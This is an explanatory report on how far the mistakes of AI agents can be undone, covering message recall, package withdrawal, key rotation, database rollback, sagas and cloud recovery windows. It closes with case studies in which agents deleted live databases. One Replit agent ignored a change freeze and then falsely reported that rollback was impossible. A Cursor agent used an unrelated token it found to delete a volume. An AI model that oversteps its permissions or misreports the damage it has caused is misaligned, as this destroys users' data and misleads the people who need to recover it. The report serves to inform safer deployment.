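WhatsApp's limit is the most generous for private messages, but the sender can't be sure that the deletion worked. WhatsApp's own notes, reprinted by The News International, warn that recipients may see a message before it disappears and that the sender gets no alert if the deletion fails. Business Insider India's *WhatsApp ‘Delete for everyone’* adds that photos may stay in the Photos app of a recipient's iPhone after they disappear from the chat. Both articles are several years old, so WhatsApp may have fixed some of this. Outlook would be better for an agent that has to report whether it undid a mistake, because it gives the sender a status for each recipient.

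Deleting a message may also destroy the only record of what an agent told people, because Slack warns that ordinary deletion is permanent. According to Slack, paid workspaces can choose a setting that keeps all messages and tracks edits and deletions. An operator that lets agents post in Slack should probably turn it on, so that an agent can take a message down without hiding the mistake from investigators.

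### Withdrawing something published

Someone who posts publicly usually can't find out everyone who has read the post. Deleting it removes it from their page, but readers may have taken screenshots, and other sites may have copied it.

Withdrawing published software can also break other people's projects that depend on it. Programmers share reusable code, called packages, through public registries such as npm, which serves JavaScript. A package may depend on other packages, which the programmer's tools download automatically. If an agent publishes a package that formats dates and withdraws it after 400 other projects have started using it, those projects may no longer install properly.

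The rules of npm protect those owners. In the first 72 hours, the publisher can withdraw a new package as long as no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the publisher can withdraw it only if it meets three conditions:

- No other package in the registry depends on it.
- It had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.
- It has a single owner.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, explains that download limits on deletion exist because deleting a package few people have downloaded does less damage than deleting one with millions of downloads.

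An operator can't rely on having the full 72 hours, since a stranger could publish a package that depends on the agent's after ten minutes and block the withdrawal. The publisher can then only deprecate the package, which adds a warning but leaves it available. Even a successful withdrawal doesn't fully undo the publication, because nobody can ever use the same name and version number together again. If the agent withdraws version 1.1.0 to fix a mistake, it has to publish the repaired code under another number.

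### Why people replace a leaked key

Programs identify themselves to online services with keys, long strings of characters that work like passwords. An agent that publishes a package may accidentally include a key, for example in a settings file it should have left out.

The publisher may have 72 hours to withdraw the package, but withdrawing it would be far too slow to stop the key inside from spreading. npm explains in an older post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, that several thousand private copies of the registry exist and that each new package reaches all of them within two or three seconds. npm can delete its own copy but not the others. It describes the published data as "irreversibly public" and tells publishers to change whatever secrets they can.

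Replacing a leaked key works because a key is useful only while the service accepts it. The owner creates a new key, gives it to the programs that need it, and tells the service to reject the old one. The old key is then useless, however many people have copied it. If the leak is public, it is usually safer to cancel the old key first, even though some programs will stop working until they have the new one.

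Replacing the key doesn't undo anything a stranger has already done with it. If someone used it to copy the customer database, the company has a second disclosure, which new keys won't fix. The owner also needs to check the service's records for any use of the old key between the leak and the cancellation.

The same approach works for other information whose value depends on something the owner can change. A bank can issue a new card number, and a company can move a confidential meeting to another building. But nobody can change an employee's medical history, and making a leaked salary spreadsheet out of date would mean changing everyone's salary, which would be expensive.

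### When deletion helps

Deleting a message or document removes a copy of the information but doesn't make readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about public messages. Deleting a message before anyone opens it, however, can prevent the harm completely.

Suppose the agent emails the salary spreadsheet to all 200 employees at ten in the evening, and someone recalls it ten minutes later. Each employee has a 3% chance of having opened it by then, independently of the others. On average, the recall stops all but six people from seeing the salaries. But the chance that nobody has seen them is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If the agent had sent the file to only five people, that chance would be 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

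Whether this recall succeeded depends on the kind of harm the message could do. If the company mainly worries about 200 people comparing their pay, the recall has prevented most of the damage, provided the six don't tell everyone else. If the message revealed a secret merger, the recall has almost certainly failed, because one reader with a brokerage account could do the damage by trading on the news.

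Deletion can help even after someone has read the message. A colleague who glanced at a file of 200 salaries will remember a few of them but can't look up the rest or prove what it contained. Deletion helps less with a short message such as "we're closing the Leeds office", which a reader can remember in full.

These benefits make it worth deleting quickly after a mistake, but they are a poor reason to let an agent send confidential material unsupervised. Nobody knows before the agent sends a message how soon the recipients will open it, and software may copy it at once, as it does with packages on npm. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that delivery to outsiders counts as irreversible is therefore a sensible default, even though the sender will sometimes manage to delete a message before anyone reads or copies it.

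A deletion may also draw attention to the mistake. A WhatsApp contact who sees "This message was deleted" may well ask what it said. Microsoft originally made recalls silent because it believed most senders would prefer that. Some recipients were confused when messages they had read disappeared, so administrators can now turn on recipient notifications.

### Disclosures and false statements

A correction can partly repair a false statement, such as a wrong meeting time, but it can't repair a disclosure. If a company emailed salaries to the wrong Sam, a follow-up explaining that they were confidential would only confirm that they were real.

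Suppose a shop's agent tells 1,000 customers that the shop closes at six on Christmas Eve, when it closes at four. If the shop only deletes the message, customers who haven't read it won't be misled, but those who have may still turn up at five, so they need a correction. Outlook's recall feature has an option to delete the original message and send a replacement.

Editing can serve the same purpose in a chat. iMessage users have 15 minutes to edit a message, and the recipient can see the earlier versions, according to WHYY's *iPhone users can now edit and unsend text messages*. This visible history is useful when someone corrects a false statement, because readers can see what changed, but it also means that editing out confidential information doesn't stop the recipient from reading it.

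A correction works only for people who read it before they act. The shop can write to the same 1,000 addresses, but it doesn't know who forwarded the first message or told a neighbour. A customer who has made a wasted journey may want an apology or a voucher as well. Someone who corrects a public post may have no way to reach the people who saw the original and never came back.

Some messages do both kinds of harm. When the shop's agent in the earlier example mixed up two customers with the same name, it may have wrongly told one that their account was closed and included the other's real home address. The shop can correct the statement about the account in one sentence, but it can't make the recipient forget the address.

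## What can a database roll back, and what can it not?

A company can often restore its own database exactly as it was, but it can't make a customer forget an address. Restoring the database is easiest before a change is final, because most database programs can still cancel it with a single command. After that, the company needs other methods, some of which can destroy newer data.

### A transfer between two accounts

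*Transactions*, part of the manual for the widely used free database program PostgreSQL, uses the example of Alice paying Bob $100. The bank's database stores a balance for each customer and a total for each branch, so the payment takes four changes. The database must subtract $100 from Alice's balance and her branch's total, then add $100 to Bob's balance and his branch's total. If the system crashed halfway, Alice would lose $100 and Bob wouldn't receive it.

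To prevent this, the bank's software groups the four changes into a transaction:

1. It sends the command BEGIN.
2. It makes the four changes one after another.
3. It checks the result. If Alice's balance has fallen below zero, for example, it sends ROLLBACK, and the database cancels all four changes.
4. Otherwise it sends COMMIT, and all four changes become permanent together.

Atomicity guarantees that either all the changes take effect or none do, even if the system crashes partway through. Isolation guarantees that other users don't see unfinished changes, so if an auditor adds up the branch totals during the transfer, the sum won't be $100 short.

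The software can also set a savepoint partway through a transaction and return to it. If it credits Bob instead of Wally by mistake, it can cancel that credit, keep the debit from Alice, and then credit Wally.

A database can roll back a transaction because it keeps a log of changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) says a typical log record contains the transaction's name, the time, the item changed, and the item's old and new values. To roll back a transaction, the database works backwards through its records and restores each old value. If a disk failure destroys the current data, the database starts from an older copy and works forwards, applying the new values. Both processes need the log, so databases usually keep copies of it on several devices that are unlikely to fail together.

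An agent can use a transaction to stage its changes, inspect the result, and only then commit. This works only if the transaction stays open during the inspection. If a program sends PostgreSQL a single command without BEGIN, the database commits it at once. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small database program. The tool committed each update before it returned control, so a later ROLLBACK had nothing to cancel.

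A rollback can also leave small traces. Databases often number invoices with a counter, and PostgreSQL doesn't reuse a number when a transaction is cancelled, because other transactions would have to wait for that one to finish before getting their own numbers. If an agent creates invoice 1042 and rolls back, the next invoice will be 1043, and an auditor may ask about the missing number.

### Why rollback ends at the commit

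Before a commit, nobody else has used the new values, so the database can remove them without affecting anyone. Afterwards, other people can use them. Suppose Bob receives $100 from Alice and spends $90 of it on rent. If the bank then erased Alice's payment, Bob would have paid his rent with money he never had, so the bank would have to erase the rent payment too, and then whatever the landlord did with the money. Gray points out that these later transactions may already have committed, in which case the database can't roll them back either.

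The bank also needs a commit to remain final if the database crashes. If Bob withdraws $100 in cash, the record of the withdrawal has to survive a crash just after he leaves. PostgreSQL therefore logs a transaction's changes on disk before it reports that the transaction is complete.

If Alice's payment was a mistake, the bank has to run a second transaction that moves the money back. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another and never erase the original. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a guide to connecting business software, the correction restores the balance but leaves two transfers in the history. The correction can also fail, because Bob may already have withdrawn the money.

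### Two-phase commit

When the two accounts are in separate databases, neither can guarantee the whole transfer alone. One could commit Alice's debit while the other crashes before recording Bob's credit. Two-phase commit solves this with a coordinator, a program that checks whether each database can commit before either does.

In the first phase, the coordinator checks whether each database is ready to commit. A database replies yes only after saving its changes to disk, so it can finish the transaction even after a crash. In the second phase, the coordinator tells both databases to commit if both replied yes, and otherwise to roll back. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks each partner for consent and pronounces them married only if both say "I do".

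A database that has answered yes can no longer back out by itself. If the coordinator then stalls, the database has to keep the changes ready and the affected records locked. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* warns that a long wait also interferes with reclaiming storage space and, in extreme cases, can make the database shut down. That manual is for an older version, but Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a copy of the version 17 manual, has the same warning.

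This makes two-phase commit a poor way to hold an agent's work for human approval. Suppose an agent prepares new prices for 500 products at six in the evening, and a manager will review them at nine the next morning. With two-phase commit, no other program could change those 500 records until then. The agent could instead save the new prices as a proposal in a separate table and start the transaction only once the manager agrees. The shop could keep working overnight, but the agent would then have to check that nobody had changed the old prices.

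### Actions outside the database

Gray sorts actions by what the system must do about them when a transaction fails. The system can ignore "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It must be able to undo "protected" actions, such as changing an account balance. It cannot undo "real" actions, such as paying out cash or moving an aircraft's wing flaps. In Gray's example from Greek myth, Theseus can undo his journey into the Labyrinth by following a string back out, but he cannot undo killing the Minotaur.

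Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. When Bob asks a cash machine for $100, the system writes the payout in its log as a pending instruction, commits the debit, and only then releases the notes. If it released them first and the transaction failed, Bob would have both the cash and his old balance. Each pending instruction also has a number, so that the system can discard duplicates when it goes through the log again after a crash.

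An email to a customer is a real action by this test. If an agent has to change a delivery address and confirm the change by email, it should commit the change before it sends the email. If it sends the email first and the database update then fails, the customer will have confirmation of a change that never happened.

Deferring, like staging, fails when the agent needs the result to continue. For example, the agent can't store an airline's booking number until the airline has taken the booking.

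### Sagas and a trip that falls through

Gray saw this problem in the work of a human travel agent. The customer thinks of a trip as one transaction, but the airline, the hotel and the car rental company each complete their own. If the customer cancels, the travel agent can't roll any of them back and has to cancel each booking separately.

Arranging a trip can also take days, and a database can't reasonably lock its records for that long. Gray was particularly worried about deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. He estimated that their frequency rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would cause about 16 times as many.

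*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each transaction commits as soon as it finishes, so other work can go on in between. If the saga can't continue, the system runs compensating transactions for the steps it has completed. But isolation no longer covers the whole task, so other people may act on a step that the saga later cancels. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* now recommends the method for tasks that span several services. Developers have also built agent systems on it, such as SagaLLM and STRATUS, both described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

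Suppose an agent arranges a trip to a trade fair. It books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and records how to cancel each one. Then it finds that tickets to the fair have sold out, so it starts cancelling the bookings in reverse order.

| Step | Price | Compensating step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | $480 | Cancel for a $60 fee | The airline refunds $420 |
| 2. Hotel | $350 | Cancel free of charge until 6 pm | The hotel's system doesn't respond |
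| 3. Rental car | $140 | Cancel free of charge | The rental company refunds $140 |
| 4. Fair ticket | $200 | None needed | The agent never paid |

The agent spent $970 and gets $560 back. It has lost the $60 fee for good, and the remaining $350 depends on the hotel.

The agent should try the hotel again, but its first request may have got through even though no reply came back. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* therefore recommends making each compensating step idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. "Cancel booking 7731" is idempotent, because a hotel can cancel a booking only once. "Refund $350" may not be, and an agent that sends it twice could receive $700.

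If the hotel's system doesn't respond, a person has to step in. Microsoft recommends sending an alert that explains in detail what failed, and Gray suggested in 1981 that the last resort could be to send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". If the traveller doesn't see the alert until 9 p.m., three hours after the hotel's deadline, they will probably lose the $350 as well.

Compensating steps usually run in the reverse order of the original steps. In a travel example from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, a failed payment triggers a refund and then further compensating steps. Reversing the order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, but Microsoft notes that the order needn't be exactly reversed and that some steps can run at the same time. For this trip, the agent should have cancelled the hotel first, because it was the only booking with a deadline that evening.

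Doing the steps in a better order might have avoided the cancellations. Microsoft advises designers to leave the steps they can't undo until every critical check has succeeded. If the agent had first checked that all four items were available, it would have learned before spending any money that the fair had sold out. Checking first reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because someone else could still take the last ticket between the check and the purchase.

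Sometimes the agent shouldn't undo anything. If the hotel had been full but the fair still had places, the traveller would probably have wanted to keep the flight and book another hotel. Microsoft uses a similar example and says the customer should make this decision, not the system.

### Recovery after the commit

A database owner who can't roll back a committed change may still be able to restore the old data from a backup. Suppose someone asks a shop's agent to delete 40 test orders. At 14:05 it deletes 4,000 real orders instead and commits the deletion, and nobody notices until 16:05.

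PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to return a database to a chosen moment. The owner needs a copy of the database's files and an unbroken archive of the log since the copy was made. The database starts from the copy and replays the logged changes in order until it reaches the chosen moment. The shop could stop the replay at 14:04, just before the deletion.

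The method restores everything on that database installation, so the shop would recover its 4,000 orders but lose every order placed in the following two hours. The shop could avoid that loss by restoring the backup on a second machine and copying only the missing orders into the live database. Somebody would then have to check for conflicts, such as duplicate orders from customers who noticed that an order had vanished and placed it again.

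The owner has to set all this up before anything goes wrong. The replay can take a while if the last full copy is old. It also doesn't restore the database's configuration files, so those need a separate backup if an agent can edit them. An agent that can delete the backups as well as the database can make recovery impossible.

If only a few records are wrong, the owner may be able to correct them with a reverse update, which changes just those records. Writing the old values back can erase legitimate changes made after the mistake. Suppose an account holds $100, a mistaken transaction adds $50, and the customer then deposits $20, which brings the balance to $170. Writing back the old value of $100 would erase the deposit. Subtracting the mistaken $50 gives the correct balance of $120.

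Subtraction works here because the order of additions doesn't affect the total. It would have failed if the bank had instead paid 10% interest after the mistake. The balance would have risen from $150 to $165, and subtracting $50 would have left $115 instead of the correct $110. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this method could be extended beyond adding and subtracting.

### When undoing a mistake erases later work

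Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to other people's work when someone undoes an agent's edit to a file. They used four versions of a small text file, with different characters and line endings, and four situations. In the first, nobody changed the file after the agent's edit. In the second, a later edit changed a separate paragraph, and in the third, it changed the same line as the agent. In the fourth, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand.

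The experiment tested three ways of undoing the agent's edit in every situation, for a total of 48 trials. The simplest method restored the whole old file. A more cautious one did so only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the saved original to tell the agent's changes from later ones, so that it can remove only the agent's.

| After the agent's edit | Put the whole old file back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
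|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

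In the 12 trials without a saved copy, the system treated the edit as irreversible and held it back, so there was nothing to undo.

In all eight trials with later work, restoring the whole file erased that work, which is unsurprising because the old copy replaces everything in the file. The merge results are more useful because they show that software can sometimes remove a mistake without harming later work. But when two people have changed the same line, someone has to decide which words to keep, and the agent's mistake stays in the file until they do.

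Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 situations, using two sample texts in each. They repeated all 32 trials and got the same results.

A commit in Git is a saved version of a project. The standard way to undo one is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one version and leaves the files alone. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. But when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset lost Git's markers that a merge was in progress. The files looked right, but if a programmer committed them again, Git would record an ordinary edit instead of a merge. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally classed Git commits as R1, or restorable, and concluded that the label needs a condition.

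The reset also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. It removed the colleague's commit from the history, because that was now the latest, and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work survived. An undo command should therefore specify which change to reverse, because the latest one may no longer be the agent's.

In SQLite, the agent created a table, and another user then added a row to it. When Waghmare and Sufi undid the agent's action by deleting the table, the row disappeared too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have counted the undo as a complete success. Anyone testing an undo should also check whether later work is still there.

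Reverse updates did better when they included a condition. If an agent wrongly changes a price from $40 to $45, a conditional correction sets it back to $40 only if it is still $45. In the tests, these updates restored the old value when nobody had changed the record since, without disturbing later edits to other records. When someone had changed the same record, the correction left the newer value in place.

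Waghmare and Sufi chose all of these small cases to probe particular claims, so the counts don't show how often an undo would destroy work in a real company. The sample texts were also only variations on the same cases. The recovery methods were part of the test setup, so an operator who installed only the classification software would have to supply them separately.

In every trial, the later edit was also finished before the undo began. In a real office, a colleague might save a file after the software checks that it is unchanged but before the software restores the old copy, and the colleague's work would be lost. A database can prevent this by checking and changing a record in a single command, as the price correction does. For an ordinary shared file, the software needs some way to keep everyone else from saving until the undo is finished.

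## How long can deleted cloud data be recovered, and what happened when agents deleted it?

Restoring a database requires a saved copy, and many companies rely on their cloud provider to make one. When an agent deletes data stored there, the provider usually keeps it for a while. How long the owner has to recover it depends on the provider, the kind of object and the settings.

### What happens after "delete"

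Google Cloud deletes data in four stages. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 an agent deletes a whole project, which is a group of files, databases and programs that a company manages together.

1. The agent sends the request through Google's web console or an API.
2. Google marks the data as deleted, usually at once, and may keep it recoverable for up to 30 days. In this case the period ends on 31 December at the latest.
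3. Google removes the data from its working systems. This generally takes about two months from the request, so until early February.
4. The last backups that contain the data expire. Google commits to finishing within about 180 days, which would be 30 May 2027.

The customer can count only on the second stage. Some of the data may remain in Google's backups for another five months, but Google keeps those for disasters such as the failure of a whole data centre. A provider can therefore sometimes restore data that its customer can't. Providers did this for two companies whose agents deleted live databases in 2026.

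### Soft delete, versions and locks

In the second stage, which engineers call soft delete, the item disappears from view but the provider keeps it for a fixed period. Google also offers this for single files and for buckets, the containers that hold them. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, the feature is on by default and keeps deleted data for seven days. An administrator can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or set it to 0 to turn the feature off. Nobody can permanently delete the file until the period ends.

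A change to the retention period applies only to later deletions. If an agent deletes 500 invoices and then sets the period to 0, the company can still restore them for seven days. But if the agent sets the period to 0 first, waits 30 seconds for the change to take effect and then deletes the invoices, the company can't restore them. An agent that is allowed to delete files should therefore not have permission to change the retention period.

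Soft delete also stops working if someone deletes the whole project. A company that chose a 90-day recovery period for its files would then have only the project's own recovery period, which is at most 30 days. The company can guard against this by keeping backups in a different project or by putting a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien.

Restoring a file can overwrite a newer one with the same name. Google then soft-deletes the newer file, so its owner can still recover it if they notice in time. A person using the web console can restore a bucket and its files together, but an agent using the API gets back an empty bucket and has to restore the files in a second operation. An agent that didn't know this might report that the files were lost.

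Versioning keeps the old version of a file whenever someone overwrites or deletes it. If a company also uses soft delete, the old version goes into soft delete when someone deletes it too. The company would lose the file only if an agent deleted it twice and nobody noticed for at least a week.

A retention lock is stricter because it prevents a file from being deleted until it reaches a set age. This works well for backups and accounting records, but less well for personal data, which a company may have to erase when a customer asks.

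Google charges for soft-deleted files until their retention period ends, and it recommends turning soft delete off for temporary files. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, announced that it would disable soft delete on all the Google buckets it creates, to save its customers the cost of a feature it considered unnecessary there. An administrator can also turn the default off for a whole organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete*. Operators should therefore check the setting on each bucket an agent can reach, even if the provider turns soft delete on by default.

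### Why deleting a key destroys the data

Cloud providers normally encrypt the data they store, and nobody can read it without the right key. A common type of key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, too many for anyone to try. Deleting the key immediately makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including the backups. Google does this in its file storage so that it can finish a deletion before it has overwritten every copy.

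Deleting one encryption key can therefore make millions of files unrecoverable, and the person who approves the deletion may not realise how many. AWS doesn't record how much data each key in its Key Management Service has encrypted, so customers have to work it out from past usage.

AWS makes customers wait before it deletes a key. The wait is 30 days by default, and customers can shorten it to as few as seven, but nobody can skip it. This is a delay rather than an undo window, because the key still exists and the customer can cancel the deletion until the last day.

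The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so programs that need it fail and somebody is likely to investigate. The customer can also set an alarm for attempts to use the key. However, the failure may come late, because many AWS services use the main key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the data. A database that has already unlocked its second key may run normally for a week and fail only when it restarts, after a seven-day wait could already be over.

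AWS recommends that anyone unsure about deleting a key disable it instead, since they can enable it again at any time. An operator could let an agent disable keys and leave deletion to a person.

### Recovery periods by provider

The table also covers three smaller providers. Tigris stores files, and its *Soft Delete* explains that customers have to turn the feature on after they create a bucket. Replit and Railway host software their customers build. Replit's *Data recovery* gives the periods for its databases. Railway's periods come from an employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and date from April 2026. Google last updated its text on projects and accounts in May 2024. The other periods applied in late 2026.

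| Object | How long the customer can recover it | On by default? | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: stored file | 7 days, adjustable up to 90 | Yes, for most buckets | Yes |
| Google Cloud: bucket | 7 days, adjustable up to 90 | Yes, for most buckets | Yes |
| Tigris: stored file | 7 to 90 days | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud: whole project | Up to 30 days | Yes | Google mentions no switch |
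| Google: user account | Up to 30 days, depending on past activity | Google may apply it | Google mentions no switch |
| AWS: encryption key | 30 days, adjustable down to 7 | Yes | No |
| AWS: key material that the customer supplied | As long as the customer keeps a copy to import again | No, the customer has to keep the copy | Not applicable |
| Replit: live database | 7 days on the Core plan, 28 on Pro and Teams | Yes | No switch mentioned, but moving from Pro to Core cuts it to 7 days |
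| Replit: development database | Back to any checkpoint that Replit's agent has saved | Yes | Replit mentions no switch |
| Railway: volume (the storage that holds a database) | 48 hours | Yes | Railway mentions no switch |
| Railway: whole project | 48 hours | Yes | Railway mentions no switch |

A customer who deletes only the key material they supplied can make the key work again by importing the same material. If they delete the key itself, the material may not help, because AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts) to that particular key.

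### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database because Replit used one database for both development and real customer data, which Lemkin hadn't known.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr doesn't say exactly which commands the agent ran or how soon Lemkin noticed.

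The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to the 18 July posts that LatestLY reprinted. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated and that Replit now makes it search the documentation.

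Lemkin got the records back, but it isn't clear how much else he lost. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports about 100 hours of lost work. SaaStr gives the same figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion, so heise may have confused the two. Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, so he may have lost some recent changes.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent that said data was lost. He was right to check, because a user who believes a false report of data loss may not try to restore the data until it is too late. Under Replit's current terms, a Core customer who believed the agent for eight days could no longer restore the database.

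### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The engineer Alexey Grigorev runs a platform that holds two and a half years of homework and projects from DataTalks.Club's online courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes the deletion of the platform's production database.

Grigorev manages his cloud infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages, called a state file. He let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code run Terraform with access to his AWS account, and the deletion happened in four steps:

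1. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev asked the agent to deploy a new website. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of his infrastructure and started building duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent put it in place of the current one, which he didn't notice.
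4. The agent ran "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. The file now listed the live course platform.

Before the last step, the agent had explained that Terraform should remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue, so an approval gate might not have prevented the deletion. He would have needed to see the list of what Terraform was about to delete.

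He soon found that the platform was down. AWS makes a snapshot of the database every night, but the deletion had removed all the snapshots he could see. At about midnight he paid for faster support, which added roughly 10% to his bill, and within an hour AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

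Grigorev says the database was fully restored. But if AWS restored it from the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would lack anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

He had also turned down the agent's advice to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, because combining them saved $5 to $10 a month. Keeping them separate could have prevented the accident.

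### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. An AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database at Railway on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion two days later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

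The agent was working on a test system when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required a token (a password for programs). It found one in an unrelated file. Jer Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway's API a single "volumeDelete" command, and within nine seconds PocketOS had lost the live database and the backups stored with it.

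Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

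Railway then recovered PocketOS's whole database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site. PocketOS still lost several days of normal business.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the website didn't make the choice obvious. They agree on the more important fault, which was that the API deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window.

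Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported using the same command on the wrong volume and asked whether Railway had a backup (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. No recovery appears in the thread, although the customer had also opened a second one.

If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, it probably had one for that volume too. Crane's post attracted far more attention than the forum thread, which may explain the different results. A customer can't count on the provider making a special effort, so an operator should treat such a deletion as irreversible unless the provider promises a recovery period.

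### A comparison that emptied a database, July 2026

In the fourth case, the agent reported the damage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can rebuild one version in a scratch database, which it empties first. The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as the address of the scratch database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, then rebuilt the structure from an outdated description that left out two of the tables.

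Within minutes the agent stopped work and wrote that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups and copies elsewhere restored most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

The story rests on one person's post, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who classifies commands by name. A rule that let agents run comparisons freely but stopped them before deletions would probably have allowed this command. Whether the command is harmless depends on the address the agent supplies.

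### Why the data was exposed and hard to restore

None of the four tasks required the agent to delete live data. The agents could delete it because Replit used one database for both development and customers, Grigorev used one Terraform setup for two projects, Crane's token gave access to the whole account, and the fourth developer had connected the agent to the live site.

Written instructions didn't make up for this. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and PocketOS's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it by mistake, even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

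At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the same credentials could delete both the database and the ordinary backups. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. A separate account that the agent can't access would protect them better.

Some protections existed but were off or didn't apply. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS only after the accident. He notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off with a command, so it mainly guards against accidents. Railway had built its 48-hour undo for dashboard users, but the agent used the API.

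In three of the cases, the owner didn't know about the recovery method that eventually worked. Lemkin could use the rollback himself, while Grigorev and Crane had to wait for the provider. If they had practiced a restore, they would have known in advance which copies they could restore without the provider. Grigorev now tests his backups every night with a program that builds a new database from the latest one and checks that it can read a table.

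The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were quick to detect, because a website stops working without its database. A 48-hour recovery window would have been ample for both. But even 90 days could be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit.

### Why the reports don't give a rate

These cases show how agents can delete data, but not how often they do. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would require the total number of risky actions agents took. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they took a million such actions, or one in 5.3 million if they took a billion.

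The count of failures is uncertain too. If an agent deletes a folder and a colleague restores it from the recycle bin, nobody writes an article about it. Companies may also keep serious losses quiet to avoid alarming customers. The known cases tend to be dramatic, such as Claude Code's alleged deletion in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. They also tend to come from people willing to describe their mistakes in public, and people who got their data back may be more willing to do so. These four cases therefore don't show that owners usually recover their data.

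Some reports are also wrong about the cause. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted a whole series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the series again, and TV4 postponed it to 2027.

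## When does the law allow a contract to be cancelled?

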